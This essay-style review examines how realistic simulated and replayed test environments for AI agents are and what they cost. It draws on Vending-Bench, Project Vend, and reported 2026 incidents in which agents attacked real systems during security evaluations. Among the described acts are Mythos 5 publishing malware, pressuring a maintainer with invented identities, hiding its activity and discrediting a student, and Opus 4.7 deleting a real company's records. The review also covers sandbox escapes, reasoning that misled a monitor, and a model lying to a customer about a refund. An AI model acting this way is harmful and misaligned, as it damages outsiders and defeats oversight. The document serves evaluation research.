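Simulators in other fields have a similar limitation. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) tests a simulator built from historical product data. Its forecasts were better calibrated for products that had operated under the simulated policy than for products that had operated under a different one. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the second group's results came from a policy other than the one simulated. The study still warns that data collected under one policy may not describe what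 happens under another, and replacing an agent with a new model is a change of policy.

Read-only access lets the simulator look up a customer's account but not change it. If the agent corrects the flat number and then reopens the account, the real service will still return the old number, so the simulator has to store the correction and put it into the result itself. For local files, the simulator can run the agent's commands on its own copy of the code, so the changes really happen there. For everything on the network, it has to keep track of changes that were never made. The service may also have changed since the original conversation, which is a problem unless someone saved a copy at the time.

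People are even harder to replay. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) starts from real sessions but has a language model play the user, based on a profile of the original person. The new agent gets the original opening message and files, in a sandbox that keeps its changes. The replay can continue when the new agent does something that isn't in the record, but the model invents the user's reactions. The replays stopped after at most 30 user turns, while the longer projects in the study had a median of 26 and a tenth of them had more than about 65.

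OpenAI's method avoids these problems by ending the test after one response, so nobody has to invent the customer's reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments, so stopping early may lose little when testing for common kinds of misbehaviour in chat.

Replays could lose more when an agent works for hours. In the UK institute's replication of the July incident, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. A replay of an earlier model's work would put Mythos 5 in a situation that the earlier model had created, and would stop before Mythos 5's own reasoning had much time to drift. An evaluator could start replays from many points in the record, but the new model would still be continuing from the earlier model's decisions.

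The strongest version of the claim is therefore false, because a replayed test can contain hours of feedback that is consistent because it is real. But that feedback responds to the old agent's actions. Once the new agent does something different, the evaluator has to produce the consequences, and OpenAI's results cover only one turn of them.

### Traces of the older model

The history in a replay also contains the older model's writing, which could affect how real the replay looks. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged real conversations that each of the six had produced. Which model had written a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how much it looked like an evaluation. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use.

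The researchers then tried to remove this effect by having the judging model rewrite the end of each conversation. Even when it regenerated the last nine messages, the original author still accounted for about as much of the variation as before. Li and colleagues recommend using records produced by models from the same family as the judge. OpenAI can do this easily because it uses each new GPT-5 model to replay conversations with the previous one, but an outside evaluator with a mixed collection of public transcripts may not be able to.

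Outside evaluators also have to work with older and less representative records. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat are still informative, but it contains chats rather than long agent runs, so it is little help in simulating tools.

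### Adding a test to a real history

Replay on its own can find only the misbehaviour that ordinary requests bring out. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Replay also can't test a kind of high-stakes task that nobody has yet given a model, because no record of it exists.

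Ivanov and Africa (2026) get around this in *LURE* by replaying a realistic agent trajectory and adding a test prompt at the end. For example, an agent might read a long session of routine work and then receive a request that gives it a chance to sabotage safety research. They built such tests for sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

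They report that models found these tests much harder to tell apart from real use than widely used benchmarks or tests from synthetic generators, and that the most realistic tests came close to real conversations with users. This fits Lim and Neo's finding that audits that continued real sessions looked almost as realistic as the sessions themselves.

The added prompt brings back the problem of suspicious tasks. A real history gives the agent no reason to doubt its surroundings, but the agent can still find the final request odd, particularly if it has little to do with the earlier work. The evaluator has to write a request that tests for something rare and still looks like what this user would ask next. This is hard, but the evaluator only has to write one message instead of simulating a whole world.

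The method may also be harder to use for agents that do more than read and write text. In forum comments, Ivanov says realistic chat tests are much easier to build than realistic agent tests, and text-based agent tests are easier than those involving the internet or a computer screen. He also reports that making a highly realistic alignment test less realistic did not change how models behaved, though he notes that a similar experiment by others found that it did.

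## What it costs to keep a simulated world consistent

Vojta argues that keeping a simulated world consistent over a long task costs the evaluator too much. Whether it does depends on how it compares with running the agent on live systems, which also takes money, time and staff. Researchers rarely publish their working hours or bills for either approach, though they usually give the length of their runs and sometimes the amount of text the models processed. The cost also depends heavily on what the agent can change.

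### Files and code

Files are the easiest kind of state to keep consistent, because the evaluator can copy them into a sandbox, and a longer run adds no extra work. After each run, the evaluator deletes the copy and starts the next run from the original.

A simulated world is harder to keep consistent when the files depend on something outside the copy, such as a package the agent has to download or a colleague who edits the same code. A faithful version needs a snapshot from the right moment and a substitute for each outside service. Williams and colleagues already had such snapshots for the coding sessions they replayed, so a large company with good records can provide them. To improve the model that simulated the rest, they had AI agents rewrite its instructions over eight rounds, alternating between making the simulator more convincing and making a judge harder to fool. Williams and colleagues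 don't report the computing cost or the staff time.

### Accounts and online services

A simulated account needs a database and tools that read and change it. One person can build a small version. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, invented a Hong Kong asset manager to test whether an agent under pressure from its boss would email people who had not agreed to receive marketing. The agent had six simulated tools, including a search of 415 invented contacts, a portfolio lookup, and an email tool that logged each message and reported success.

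During pilot runs, the sandbox returned wrong results in four ways without any error message:

- If the agent wrote a search in a form the tool didn't recognise, it got an empty list, as if no contact matched.
- If it misspelled the name of a field, the tool ignored that filter and returned the whole database, while the agent believed it had narrowed the search.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't detect its own mistakes.
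- The tool kept contacts in the order a script had generated them, so a broad search returned the fifty most clearly eligible people. The agent could never reach the people it was supposed to leave alone.

The last fault made it almost impossible for the agent to fail the test. No automatic check caught it, and Voroshilov found it only by searching the sandbox for ways it might be protecting the agent. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. These 51 runs would have filled more than three experimental conditions at 15 runs each. Voroshilov then wrote a script of 15 checks to confirm the repairs before starting any more runs.

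Vojta's argument depends on the agent noticing an inconsistency. Here the wrong results looked like ordinary answers and changed what the agent did without giving it an obvious reason to doubt the database. The evaluator could have published a reassuring result that came from how a list was sorted.

For this kind of state, checking can therefore take more work than building. Longer tasks probably need more checking, because an agent that searches more will try more kinds of search that the builder did not expect.

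A realistic database also has to include the kinds of contradictions found in a real office's records, without introducing others by mistake. Voroshilov deliberately added 15 duplicate records that contradicted the originals, because small firms keep records like that. As a result, even when agents were under no pressure, about 10% of the people they emailed were people whose eligibility couldn't be proved from the records.

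### People

A long-running simulation needs very little computation to represent people if they don't have to talk. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. It comes from the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The model GPT-4o estimated each product's normal price, normal sales and sensitivity of demand to price. A program stored these values and used them to calculate each day's sales, adjusting for the weekday, month, weather and product range and adding some random noise.

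Simulating customers from stored values costs almost nothing per day, and the customers stay consistent because the same values determine all their purchases. But these customers can only choose whether to buy what is in the machine.

In *Vending-Bench*, when the agent emails a wholesaler that exists in the real world, GPT-4o writes a reply the next simulated morning, using facts from a web search. These replies make the simulated world harder to keep consistent. If GPT-4o offers a discount in one email, for example, the simulation has to apply it to the next order.

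Simulated people also tend not to follow things up. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the two founders, describes a later run in which a simulated customer asked for a refund on a faulty product. Claude Opus 4.6 promised the refund, then decided that every dollar mattered and never paid it. The interviewer pointed out that the simulation had no consequences for the lie. A real customer might have written again, posted a bad review or complained to their bank.

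Voroshilov's simulated manager was even simpler. Its six prepared complaints and five stock answers to the agent's questions were enough to test the agent under pressure.

A faithful simulation needs either a model with a stored memory for each person or paid human actors. None of these studies reports what human actors would cost. The cost would depend on how often the agent needs a reply. One customer with a wrong address might take an actor a few minutes, while a busy shop might need full-time staff.

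### Other agents

When a test needs other AI agents, an evaluator can run actual models instead of simulating them. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, four models each run a business, share suppliers and can email each other. The main extra requirement is the computing for four agents instead of one.

Agents can also behave strangely together when nothing is wrong with the environment. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a real shop where the shopkeeping agent and its AI manager sometimes wrote to each other all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". An evaluator who saw this in a test transcript might have mistaken it for a flaw in the simulation.

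### Clocks and outside events

In *Vending-Bench*, each tool call moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning. Most runs took five to ten real hours. The longest-lasting model, o3-mini, reached 222 simulated days, which would take more than seven months in a live test.

Skipping time takes almost no resources, but an agent could notice the skip, as it could the clocks in the lunar habitat and *Trilemma*. According to Claude World, a website about Claude, Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" while planning its business.

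Outside events are harder to keep consistent. *Vending-Bench* simulates weather with a set of multipliers, but its search tool uses the real web, which makes the simulated world less consistent. If the simulated calendar starts today, then after 222 simulated days the agent's date is seven months later than the newest web page.

An evaluator can freeze the web instead. Zhu and colleagues point to BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents. This makes runs comparable, but no news arrives during the task. A faithful version of a year-long task would need a year of invented news, prices and competitors that are consistent with each other. The word "prohibitive" seems most plausible for a simulation like this, but none of these studies attempts one or estimates its cost.

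Most tasks need far less of the outside world. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a newer version that covers a simulated year and adds disruptions such as delays and suppliers who work against the agent. The designers drew on their experience with real shops, so evaluators can use live tests to learn which events are worth simulating.

### The same shop, simulated and real

Andon Labs and Anthropic also ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report covers the first phase, in early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop under the name Claudius.

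| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Up to 2,000 messages, usually 5–10 hours | About a month |
| Repeats | Five per model | One shop |
| Customers | A sales formula | Anthropic employees, through Slack |
| Suppliers | Emails written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs staff posing as a wholesaler |
| Restocking | A second AI agent | People, at an hourly fee |
| Published running cost | About 25 million tokens per run | No total |

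The agent probably accounts for most of those 25 million tokens, because it rereads up to 30,000 tokens of history each time it acts. If half of the 2,000 messages are its own, it reads up to 30 million tokens, not counting those used to simulate suppliers. The founders told Latent Space that rerunning the most advanced models is expensive, and that the first version cost more than it needed to because it couldn't reuse text the model had already processed. The agent's reading costs money in a live test too, so it isn't a reason to prefer either kind of test.

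The founders also said the first version of the real shop took about three days to build. They reused almost all the simulation's code and replaced the simulated parts, though they later regretted some of the shortcuts. They did not say how long they spent on the simulation itself.

The real customers did things that the sales formula could not produce. Employees ordered tungsten cubes, talked Claudius into discounts and offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The founders had expected the agent to compare snack sales and adjust its stock. In the second phase, one employee proposed a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids, and another persuaded Claudius that he had won an election for chief executive.

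These differences seem to have affected the results. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average of $2,218, while the newer Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the real shop. The two tests also used different models, tools and products, but a shop is easier to run when simulated customers never ask for a discount.

The simulation did foreshadow another kind of failure. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly treated its orders as delivered, couldn't stock the machine and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to do this and kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Nobody had programmed the FBI to reply, and the agent's messages became more and more urgent. A real shopkeeper could have closed the shop or reached somebody by phone, so gaps in the simulated world contributed to the agent's behaviour. But the agent also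 treated the fee as theft and didn't question whether the business was real.

Claudius had a similar episode in the real shop. It recalled a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver products in person in a blue blazer. When employees objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. The contradictions came from the agent's own false memories, even though its surroundings were mostly real.

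Claudius's surroundings were mostly real, but its email tool could not send real emails. Claudius also discovered that it was communicating through Slack, although its instructions said email. Anthropic doesn't know whether this contributed to the episode. Neither of its reports mentions Claudius calling the shop a simulation.

Later models did recognise that the business was simulated. In a Radio Royal news story, Andon Labs researchers say Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, describes the model Fable considering whether to withhold a refund because a simulated customer could not suffer. These examples show that a simulation can be affordable and useful for comparing models' business skills but still be a poor test of how they treat customers. They don't show that the real shop was more convincing, because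 the models that recognised the simulation were much newer than Claudius.

### What live testing costs

Voroshilov's study gives a good reason not to test live. When the agent's instructions didn't say who was eligible, it addressed emails to up to 220 people. In the three largest runs, at least 94% of the recipients hadn't given consent that the firm could prove. The maximum penalty for such marketing in Hong Kong is three years in prison. The emails went only to a log, so the test could measure this behaviour without breaking the law. The security evaluations that accidentally reached real organisations in 2026 lacked this protection.

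Evaluators can reduce the danger by limiting what a live agent can do, but the limits make the test less realistic. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius still couldn't make payments and had to ask a person before each purchase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines in company offices, where Andon Labs staff may help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

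The customers in a live test may not be typical either. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius from the start, and their gradual loss of interest helped the shop's results in the second phase. Anthropic still argues that simulations "only get you so far", because the shop produced situations that nobody would have thought to script. That is a good reason to run some live tests, but repeatable tests are still needed.

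Live runs can't be repeated exactly. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, which lost 6,000 (currency unspecified) over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results seemed to improve after the company put GPT-5.5 in charge, but Gemini had managed the café during the publicity around its opening, so the two models faced different conditions. Petersson calls this the "N = 1" problem.

Time is the most predictable drawback of live testing. Epoch AI reports that *Vending-Bench 2* averages each model's results over five simulated years. A live version would need five years in one shop or one year in five shops, which would have different customers. Either would take too long for a developer that wants to release a new model within weeks.

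Andon Labs has tried to get around this by copying a real business at a chosen moment and continuing the copy in simulation, a form of replay. Gemini had been running the company's AI radio station when it played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. In simulation, the company repeated the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A model with no failures in 25 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence), but the original incident alone couldn't be used to estimate a rate.

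Petersson reports that models in these copies seemed much less aware that they were in a simulation, especially during the first few turns. This follows from Vojta's argument if the simulated continuation gradually reveals its flaws, though Petersson gives no figures for later turns. In a demonstration, an agent in a fresh copy of the company's San Francisco store said it was running a real store.

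### Consistency where the agent looks

A simulated world doesn't have to be consistent in places the agent never checks. In *Vending-Bench*, the agent could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read any of them. If the simulator had contradicted a sale from three months earlier, that agent would have been unlikely to notice.

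Evaluators can sometimes predict where agents will look. Voroshilov put a sales presentation in the firm's shared storage without naming it in any instruction. When the manager asked for livelier emails and mentioned the storage, the agent opened the presentation in 17 of 20 runs. But the first two faults in the same sandbox came from searches that the tools mishandled. An agent can cause such a fault just by wording a reasonable search in a way the builder didn't expect.

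Better models can take over some of this work by generating details when the agent asks for them, probing the tools for silent errors before a run, and criticising each result before the agent sees it. This uses more computing. Critique refinement, for example, takes about 30 model calls for each simulated reply, by a simple count of its steps. None of the studies shows that this costs more than a live test of the same length.

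Many research groups have built long simulated businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests set in online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, as well as vending machines. But tests this long are unusual for agents. A chart in Petersson's talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows *Vending-Bench 2* at about 2,000 turns and the other listed tests at 175 or fewer, though Petersson warned that Claude had made the chart and that he hadn't surveyed every test.

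These tests show that researchers can afford to run a simulated world for thousands of steps, but not that they can afford one that a capable model won't recognise as a simulation. Models that write better simulations are also better at finding flaws in them, and a new model may check something that no earlier agent did.

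## Long runs that reached the real internet

In 2026, several AI companies and the UK institute found that agents had acted against real systems and people during tests. The runs were long, and the agents got feedback from working websites, real companies and, in one case, people who objected to what the agent was doing. These runs show what a few models concluded when they had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real.

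### Four exercises with an open connection

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents that began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the three that Anthropic examined in depth each contain about 1,300 to 2,100 actions.

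One outside partner, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies as Irregular, built all four exercises. Nobody at either company noticed the incidents as they happened, and Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. That review had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found nothing else as severe.

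| Model | What it reached | What it said about its surroundings | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | A machine belonging to a third party | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | A company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A public software repository and a security company | Simulated | The session timed out |
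| Internal research model | Systems near its target on the network | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation program prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the other three.

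### A model that recognised a real company

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. Within a few actions, it remarked that the website was real. It then downloaded data about the company's users and deleted records.

Opus 4.7 quickly recognised that it had reached a real system, as the argument about feedback predicts. But it also assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the site. Anthropic later interrupted copies of the run at different points and questioned the model. In 89% of answers it said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had authorisation. When the researchers then asked who had given that authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were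 not permitted. More evidence that the company was real would not have helped, because the model already accepted this but had not asked whose permission it had.

Opus 4.7 reached the same company in three other runs of the exercise. In its July account, Anthropic reports that the model eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, and that this never led it to stop.

The company's system also contained misleading signs that it was part of a test. Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Real systems keep what earlier visitors leave in them, so a system that several test agents have attacked can start to look like part of a test. Similarly, in the UK institute's July incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge,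 and later agents found and used its accounts and files.

### A genuine internet taken for a replica

The internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5, checked much more carefully whether the internet it had reached was real. Nearly 500 actions into its run, it found that its target had disappeared, because the environment shut target machines down after 24 hours. While searching for the target, the model reached the public internet, then spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning and running tests to determine if it was real.

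Some of the evidence was strong. Online services presented genuine security certificates, and the model confirmed that a certificate authority on its machine matched the fingerprint published for the real one. These checks actually ran, whereas in the institute's simulated exercises Mythos 5 had accepted a certificate check that an auditor made up. But the model also found it odd that a well-known public storage location was missing and that some replies arrived faster than it thought possible over its connection.

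The model concluded that it was in a "HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet. This is strange if Vojta's cost argument is convincing, because a working copy of the whole internet would be about the most expensive simulation imaginable. A few fast replies should count for little against that expense, but the model apparently gave almost no weight to how hard such a replica would be to build.

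Anthropic tested whether the evidence was misleading by showing each piece separately to another copy of the model. The copy judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet. In the original run, the model had read 31% that way and 38% as signs of a simulation, and had called most of the rest ambiguous. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke. When asked afterwards whether it had treated the two kinds of evidence unequally, the model always said it had, at least in part.

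The model then decided that neighbouring systems on the network were targets for other contestants. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one. About 600 actions after reaching its conclusion about the internet, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

In July, Anthropic presented this case as the most encouraging of the three. Later reruns from the moment of recognition made it look more like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. But if the same reasoning carried over from one decision to the next, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

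### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions. By about the 70th, its plan was to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, for its fictional target to install.

At action 81, Mythos 5 took the site's protection against automated registration as a sign that it was on the real internet. It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not acceptable. But in the same passage it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, this was because it didn't recognise the organisations that had signed the sites' certificates and because the systems' date was in 2026. The organisations were genuine, and the year really was 2026.

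Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions before it published the package. It spent much of that time trying to open accounts and to find a phone number and the money to pay for it. Anthropic points out that a security exercise is unlikely to require steps like these. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise and used credentials from one of them to enter that company's database.

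Separate copies of Mythos 5 again judged the evidence much more accurately than the model had during its run. When shown each tool result on its own, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27%.

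This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies had not read the prompt that called the environment a simulation. Such a prompt gives an agent good reason to start out doubtful. If prompts like this were wrong in one evaluation in a thousand, the odds that the internet is real would start at 1:999. Ten independent results, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds to about even. The prompt is therefore a much better excuse for Mythos 5's doubts at action 81 than for its confidence at action 1,400. By then it had dealt with email providers, payment services, a software repository and 15 outside machines, so its evidence was varied even if many individual results repeated each other.

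Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems between deciding to publish the package and publishing it. The researchers paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the decision, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share was about 60% until around action 170, about 15% by action 250, and almost zero after the first context compaction, near action 870. It was still almost zero when the model published the package. After a second compaction, near action 1,690, it rose sharply to about 40% and then settled around 30%.

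The figure should have risen during the run if the model had been accumulating evidence that its environment was real. Two of the later changes came when a summary replaced the model's history, which suggests that a summary's wording can matter as much as hundreds of observations. Anthropic notes the jumps but doesn't establish what caused them.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In five places, it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of these steps was harmful in itself, but they are consistent with the model acting as if there was little need to settle the question.

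### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, which led them to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a more critical account, identifying two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. It also said the evaluation had contributed, because a model told it has no internet access may well question whether the systems it reaches are real. It was still unclear how far the models had worked out that they were online.

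By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the July explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had said. It now attributed their conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing. The UK institute calls this motivated reasoning.

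The new explanation rests partly on the comparisons with separate copies and partly on how Mythos 5 answered questions. Its answers depended on things that had nothing to do with whether the internet was real:

- It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.
- When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.
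- In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real. Challenged about going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

The researchers also used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, 44 came with a description suggesting that it was registering those surroundings as real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. In reruns, editing the evidence to make the internet look more real changed Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions.

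There is strong evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief was unreasonable, but much weaker, inconclusive evidence that it was insincere. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model may have sincerely believed something convenient, as people do. The July explanation fails for Opus 4.7 because that model said plainly that the company was real.

Mythos 5's reasoning apparently made its actions look less dangerous to another model. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitoring system that looks for dangerous behaviour, and the system flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%.

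Anthropic has since begun asking evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". This seems sensible whichever explanation is right, because an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. A claim that turns out to be false is no longer useful, and it may lead a model to treat other parts of the test as staged.

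### A maintainer taken for a persona

The UK institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI wanted to know what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

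In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent tried to hide what it had done and to discredit the student from a second account. According to AISI, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

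This kind of feedback would be hard to plan for a simulation. Someone outside the exercise noticed the code, grew suspicious and said so in public. Mythos 5 changed its tactics in response, but it treated the objection as an obstacle rather than a reason to think it was dealing with real people.

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues found the same language in the run's compaction summary, which used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and parts of the real internet. The error could therefore persist after the evidence against it was gone. Without the original history, the agent's only record of hours of real feedback was its own summary, in which it had misinterpreted that feedback and described the maintainer as an invented character.

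When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 in their simulated replication, it often justified calling the maintainer simulated by citing details that would also fit an ordinary hobby programmer. It cited the project's instruction file for Claude in 90% of answers, the mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's profile in 83%, and the small number of downloads in 43%.

Some of Mythos 5's other reasons were circular. In 34% of answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which supports its conclusion only if attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 21%, it said the project matched the exercise's theme, but it had found the project by searching for words related to that theme, so the match was guaranteed.

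These answers come from simulated reruns in which the researchers had also reworded the summary, so they don't record what Mythos 5 thought during the live attack. AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis gave mixed results. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic has also published its own analysis of the incident.

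### Agents that knew about the test

OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack didn't depend on them believing the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, they used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated environment, then got into Hugging Face's live systems.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, says they were trying to get the solutions to their benchmark. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August investigation that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Either aim makes sense only for an agent that knows somebody is scoring it.

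Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents involving models from Meta and Google. They cite an NBC News report from September that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

### Whether a simulated test could have given warning

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly its models might behave in these conditions. Anthropic says it had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. After the incidents, it built one, using an auditor model to simulate the internet. In this test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

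Once the researchers knew what to imitate, a simulation produced such conduct in most runs, which is evidence that real feedback isn't needed to bring it out. The percentages are not forecasts of real use, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits come up in practice.

The simulation is less useful for explaining why the models did it. In every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it described something as fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it thought the infrastructure was real but the people or other parties were bots or actors. Calling its surroundings fake was correct in the simulation but a serious mistake on the live internet. A transcript from the simulation therefore can't show whether the model had noticed real flaws in the simulation or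 would have said the same thing in any surroundings.

Training may have made the mistake more likely. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models lean towards thinking they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Such justifications became less common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause for the much more severe behaviour in the incident.

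### Few cases, found by looking for harm

Anthropic's four incidents consist of seven runs, four of them by one model against one company. In all seven, the prompt asked the model to break into something, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. An agent that updates customer records for an electricity supplier has no such instruction, and it has little reason to suspect that its customers are part of a game. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how these models would interpret real feedback during that kind of work.

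Investigators also found these cases by searching for damage. If a model reached the internet by accident, recognised it and went back to its task, nobody would have reported an incident. These cases therefore probably overstate how often models misjudge real surroundings, or recognise them and ignore that knowledge. The institute's 122 runs, most of which went as intended, are a fairer sample because its agents had internet access by design and investigators reviewed the full set.

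The models differed in their training, their tasks and the evidence they saw, so comparing them is risky. In July, Anthropic saw hints that more advanced models responded better, because only the newest of its three had stopped. The later finding that this model usually carried on in reruns considerably weakens the evidence for that pattern.

Most of what is known about the Anthropic incidents also comes from Anthropic. Its researchers relied heavily on other language models to classify the agents' statements, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with each other about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its analysis. It has also agreed to let METR independently investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. The UK institute is also sharing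 its transcripts with METR.

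## Experiments that change the evidence of reality and watch what the model does

During its attack on the live internet, Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings simulated. We can't tell from the transcript whether it attacked because it believed this, or said it because it was going to attack anyway. To find out, researchers have to change only the evidence about whether the environment is real and see whether the model acts differently.

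### Rerunning a moment with one detail changed

In a method called resampling, researchers stop a recorded trajectory just before an important decision, edit something the model has seen, and run the model from that point many times. For comparison, they also run it from the unedited record. They need many runs because a model's output is partly random. If 80 of 100 runs from the original record end in an attack and only 20 of 100 from the edited record do, the edit very probably caused the difference.

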